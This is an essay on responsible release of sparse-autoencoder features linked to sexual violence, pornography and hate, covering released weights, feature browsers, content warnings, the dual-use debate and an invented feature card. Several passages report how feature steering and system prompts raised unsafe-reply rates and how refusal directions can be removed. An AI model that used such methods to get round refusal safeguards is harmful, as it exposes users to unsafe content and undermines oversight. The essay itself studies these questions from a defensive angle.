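| Feature number | A way to find the same feature and repeat a test | It saves a misuser the search |
| Dictionary weights | The means to run any test on new text | Anyone who has the model can steer any feature, and nobody can recall the files |
| Steering tool | A quick check of what a feature does | It offers the same power to people without the skill or hardware to use the weights |

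Labels also need editing, even though they look like the safest item to release. Weng and colleagues print the labels of three features linked to pornography. One label quotes a crude sexual metaphor, and another lists number codes that adult sites use to get past content filters. That list would help people evade filters as well as run them. A person should read every automated label before the team publishes it.

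Masking words can leave the most disturbing part of a passage readable. Weng and colleagues mask the sexual words in one of their printed contrast pairs, but a reader can still tell that someone is coercing a woman who is in pain. Another pair contains an insult whose masked words are easy to guess. A paraphrase such as "a first-person account of coerced sex" would tell most readers enough, though it wouldn't let them check which words activated the feature.

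These choices also affect one another. If the weights are public, anyone can run the SAE over a large text collection and rank the passages by how strongly they activate a feature, so withholding the examples hides little from a determined reader, though it still protects casual ones. Publishing a feature number is of little use to anyone who can't get the dictionary.

### What research teams have released

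Templeton and colleagues withheld passages mainly because they were unpleasant. They kept the examples for hatred and slurs out of their main text, and didn't link to the examples for the general harm feature behind "cannot". They quote Claude's self-condemnation when steered with a hatred feature, but leave out the racist parts. An appendix lists about 90 more features with short labels, under a notice that some examples include hateful content and descriptions of violence.

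The main text includes passages for a feature about biological weapons. These are general remarks about such weapons, much less offensive than slurs, and printing them added little danger. Printing the feature numbers also added little danger, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Outsiders can't use the numbers to steer it, and they can't repeat the attribution that linked the harm feature to a refusal.

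Softening a description can also mislead readers. The main text doesn't list sexual content among the subjects that activate the general harm feature, but an appendix label that seems to describe the same feature mentions the sexual exploitation of minors.

Weng and colleagues released their SAE weights, the labels and the software for exploring them. The model they studied, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is also public. They withheld the raw toxic text and the SAEs' training data, citing privacy and safety, and restricted access in their online demo. Other teams can therefore check the 1,758 labels on their own contrast pairs, but they can't retrain the SAEs on the same data to learn how much the features depend on it.

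Weng and colleagues also say they avoided releasing anything that enables jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. But they report in their appendix that amplifying single features made unsafe replies much more common, and the weights needed for such experiments are public, which weakens this assurance.

Ding and colleagues released the SAE weights for the refusal-steering method REINS in the repository *REINS-SAE* (2026), without labels or example passages. The steering settings and test prompts are in a separate code repository. The larger set of weights contains 32 SAEs with 20,480 features each, or about 655,000 unlabelled features. According to the repository's description, the quality checks don't establish the meaning or safety of any individual feature. Every release of weights should include a statement like this, because people can easily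 mistake good reconstruction scores for evidence about individual features.

Goodfire went further and removed about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. These percentages include dead features, which are never active, so they don't show how many features Goodfire removed for being harmful. The harmful ones mostly concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the company traces to the chat data it used for training.

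Removing features protects people who browse the dictionary, but a researcher studying refusals who finds no feature for sexual violence can't tell whether the SAE failed to learn one or Goodfire deleted it. A list of the removed feature numbers, each with a one-word reason such as "dead" or "violence", would solve most of this problem without showing any example passages.

### Public feature browsers

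Most people who look up features use a website. On Neuronpedia, each feature has its own linkable page, which shows the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by label or by running their own text through a model. They can also steer some models. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site's tools need no setup and no GPU (the type of chip that usually runs these models).

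Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) forbids illegal acts and abuse of other users, but has no rule about disturbing passages on feature pages. An accurate feature label gives visitors some warning, such as "phrases related to inappropriate or offensive content" for one GPT-2 Small feature. But the site has a link that opens a random feature, so a visitor could arrive at a harm feature without choosing the subject.

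People can also steer models through Neuronpedia's API, which allows 240 steering requests per hour. That limit would do little to stop someone who wants a single harmful answer. A better restriction would be to switch off steering for selected features and leave their labels and test results public.

Other sites show less by default. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) arranges features on a map and shows a feature's label when the visitor points at it. Visitors can explore the whole map without reading a passage, and a browser for harm features could start from the same view.

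Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire launched a steering interface for Llama 3 in September 2024, described in *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024). In February 2026, the company added a note to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* saying that its SAE demo and programming interface were deprecated. Researchers who rely on such a tool need to save their prompts, settings and outputs, or nobody will be able to check their results later.

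### Whether content warnings help

The most common precaution is a content warning above the examples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland et al., 2023) combined the results of 12 studies and found that warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material, but had no meaningful effect on how distressed they were afterwards. In most comparisons a warning didn't change whether people looked, and in some circumstances it made them more likely to look.

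Later studies mostly agree. In a week-long diary study at Flinders University in 2025, most of the young adults who came across warnings online went on to view the material. *Mind the Information-Gap* (Simister et al., 2023) found that the screens Instagram places over sensitive images deterred more people when the screens described the image underneath. This suggests that vague warnings make people curious.

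None of this research tested feature pages, and reading SAE examples at work differs from seeing one upsetting passage as a student in an experiment. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a notice will protect readers from distress. The better reason to include one is that readers have a right to know what they are about to see, even if knowing doesn't make it easier to read.

If passages are hidden until the reader clicks, people can scroll past without seeing the text, which a notice alone doesn't allow. This helps readers who came for something else, such as the label or the test results. It probably helps much less when someone has to read the passages, since the option to click didn't protect the moderators' mood in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

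The button should also describe the passage it reveals. A label such as "Court report of a sexual assault, no physical detail, 40 words" lets a reader judge whether she needs to see it, while "Sensitive content" doesn't help her decide and may arouse curiosity. Each click should reveal only one passage, so that she doesn't see all 20 after a single decision. The evidence for these recommendations is indirect, so a site that adopts them should measure how many visitors click and ask some of them how they felt afterwards.

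### The dispute over dual use

Defenders who know which features govern refusal can find out why a model refuses a survivor's question, check whether a detector depends on an accidental pattern, or strengthen a refusal that is too weak. Someone who wants to misuse the model can use the same knowledge to choose which part to interfere with. Researchers who publish such findings often answer that similar weaknesses were already public. Arditi and colleagues, for example, acknowledged that their work on the refusal direction made it slightly easier to remove refusals from open models, but argued that it didn't substantially change the risk because people could already do this by fine-tuning.

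For open models, this argument is good but incomplete. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, and keeping one feature number secret won't prevent that. But misuse also depends on how much money, skill and time it takes, and a new method could make it much easier without making anything new possible. Researchers can also correctly say that each paper adds only a little to earlier ones, even if the papers together add a lot.

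A fairer test compares a new method with the easiest existing one. Weng and colleagues came close to this when they compared steering against a system prompt, which takes almost no skill to write. On abusive queries in English, the system prompt alone raised the rate of unsafe replies from 0% to 77%, and steering with a profanity feature raised it to between 84% and 98%. Most of the increase was therefore possible without steering.

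For pornography, by contrast, steering had a much larger effect than the system prompt. The system prompt raised unsafe replies from 22% to 34%, while the strongest steering raised them to 74%. But the steered model scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, so it was more compliant but had lost most of its measured knowledge. These results show that "already public" can be nearly true for one subject and misleading for another, but they come from one small model and two features, so they can't settle the question for larger models.

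The harder a feature is to find, the more harm publishing its number can do. Templeton and colleagues say that finding a feature for a given purpose typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. If so, hiding the number of a topic feature in a public dictionary would delay a misuser by a few minutes. But if a team found a refusal feature only after testing many candidates, publishing its number would save a misuser that work. Even then, the number applies to only one dictionary, whereas a written method may work on many models.

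Secrecy also carries risks, because outside researchers can't test claims about features they can't access. Chanin and colleagues could show that feature absorption is widespread only because hundreds of SAEs were public. If every team had published only labels and a statement that its features worked, the problem might have gone unnoticed. A false claim that a feature prevents harmful replies would also be dangerous, because a company might rely on it.

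A sensible default is to publish the evidence about what activates a harm feature, but to be more careful with results on how to weaken refusals. For those results, a team can publish the effect size and the controls, and give the full procedure only to reviewers and to another group that agrees to repeat the experiment. The team could favour friendly reviewers when choosing who gets access, so someone outside the team should handle requests and publish how many they turn down.

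### A feature card for sexual violence

A feature card summarizes a feature's label, the evidence and the terms of access on one page. The card below is for an invented feature in a public dictionary for an open chat model. All the numbers are also invented, and the examples were written for the card.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Accounts and discussion of sexual violence |
| How to read it | This feature is active on text about sexual violence, including survivors' accounts and laws against it. Its activity does not mean that the model wants, approves of or intends sexual violence. |
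| Source of the label | A model's draft ("sexual assault crimes"), which two people corrected after testing |
| Active on texts about the subject | News 34 of 40, harmful requests 31, helpline pages 28, fiction 25, statutes 12, medical advice 9 |
| Active on matched texts about other subjects | 6 of 240 |
| Active on random web passages | 21 of 20,000, of which 15 concerned sexual violence |
| Effect on refusal | Adding the feature at a natural strength raised refusals of 200 harmless borderline requests from 6% to 21%. Harm features for other subjects raised them to 15%, and random features to 7%. |
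| Strong example | "[Name], of [town], was convicted of [offence] after a two-week trial." |
| Medium example | "Our helpline is open to anyone who has experienced [offence], however long ago." |
| Weak example | "This lesson covers consent and how to talk about it." |
| Missed example | "After an [offence], offer the patient a follow-up appointment within two weeks." |
| Public access | Label, test results, masked examples, feature number and dictionary weights |
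| Access on request | Full passages without names or places, for people checking the label; an outside reviewer replies within two weeks |
| Not available | Steering of this feature through the project's website |

The results for each kind of text are more useful than the total. The feature was active on 139 of the 240 texts about sexual violence (58%), but the rate was 85% for news reports and only 23% for medical advice. A hospital that wanted to find conversations about assault would learn from the card's separate results, and from the missed example, that this feature is a poor choice.

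Precision is about 71% (15 of 21) on the random passages, a more realistic figure than the 96% (139 of 145) on the matched sets.

Adding the feature raised refusals by 15 percentage points, but adding harm features for other subjects as a control raised them by 9, so most of the effect may come from adding any harm feature. As with the hugging prompt, this test can't show that ordinary refusals depend on the feature.

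The masks in the examples hide names, places and the offence. If the word for the offence activates the feature, the card should also give the activation on the masked version. A large drop would show that the feature depends on that word, and the card would not have to print it.

The public entries include the feature number because anyone with the dictionary could find the feature with one or two prompts. If the dictionary were private, the number would be useful only to people with access to it, and the team would have to let an outside group run the tests before anyone could rely on the results.

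The warning about how to read the feature comes directly under the label so that it appears in the screenshots people share. "Sexual violence: strongly active" looks alarming beside a chatbot's reply, even when the user had asked for a helpline number. Most screenshots would cut off a general disclaimer at the bottom of the page.
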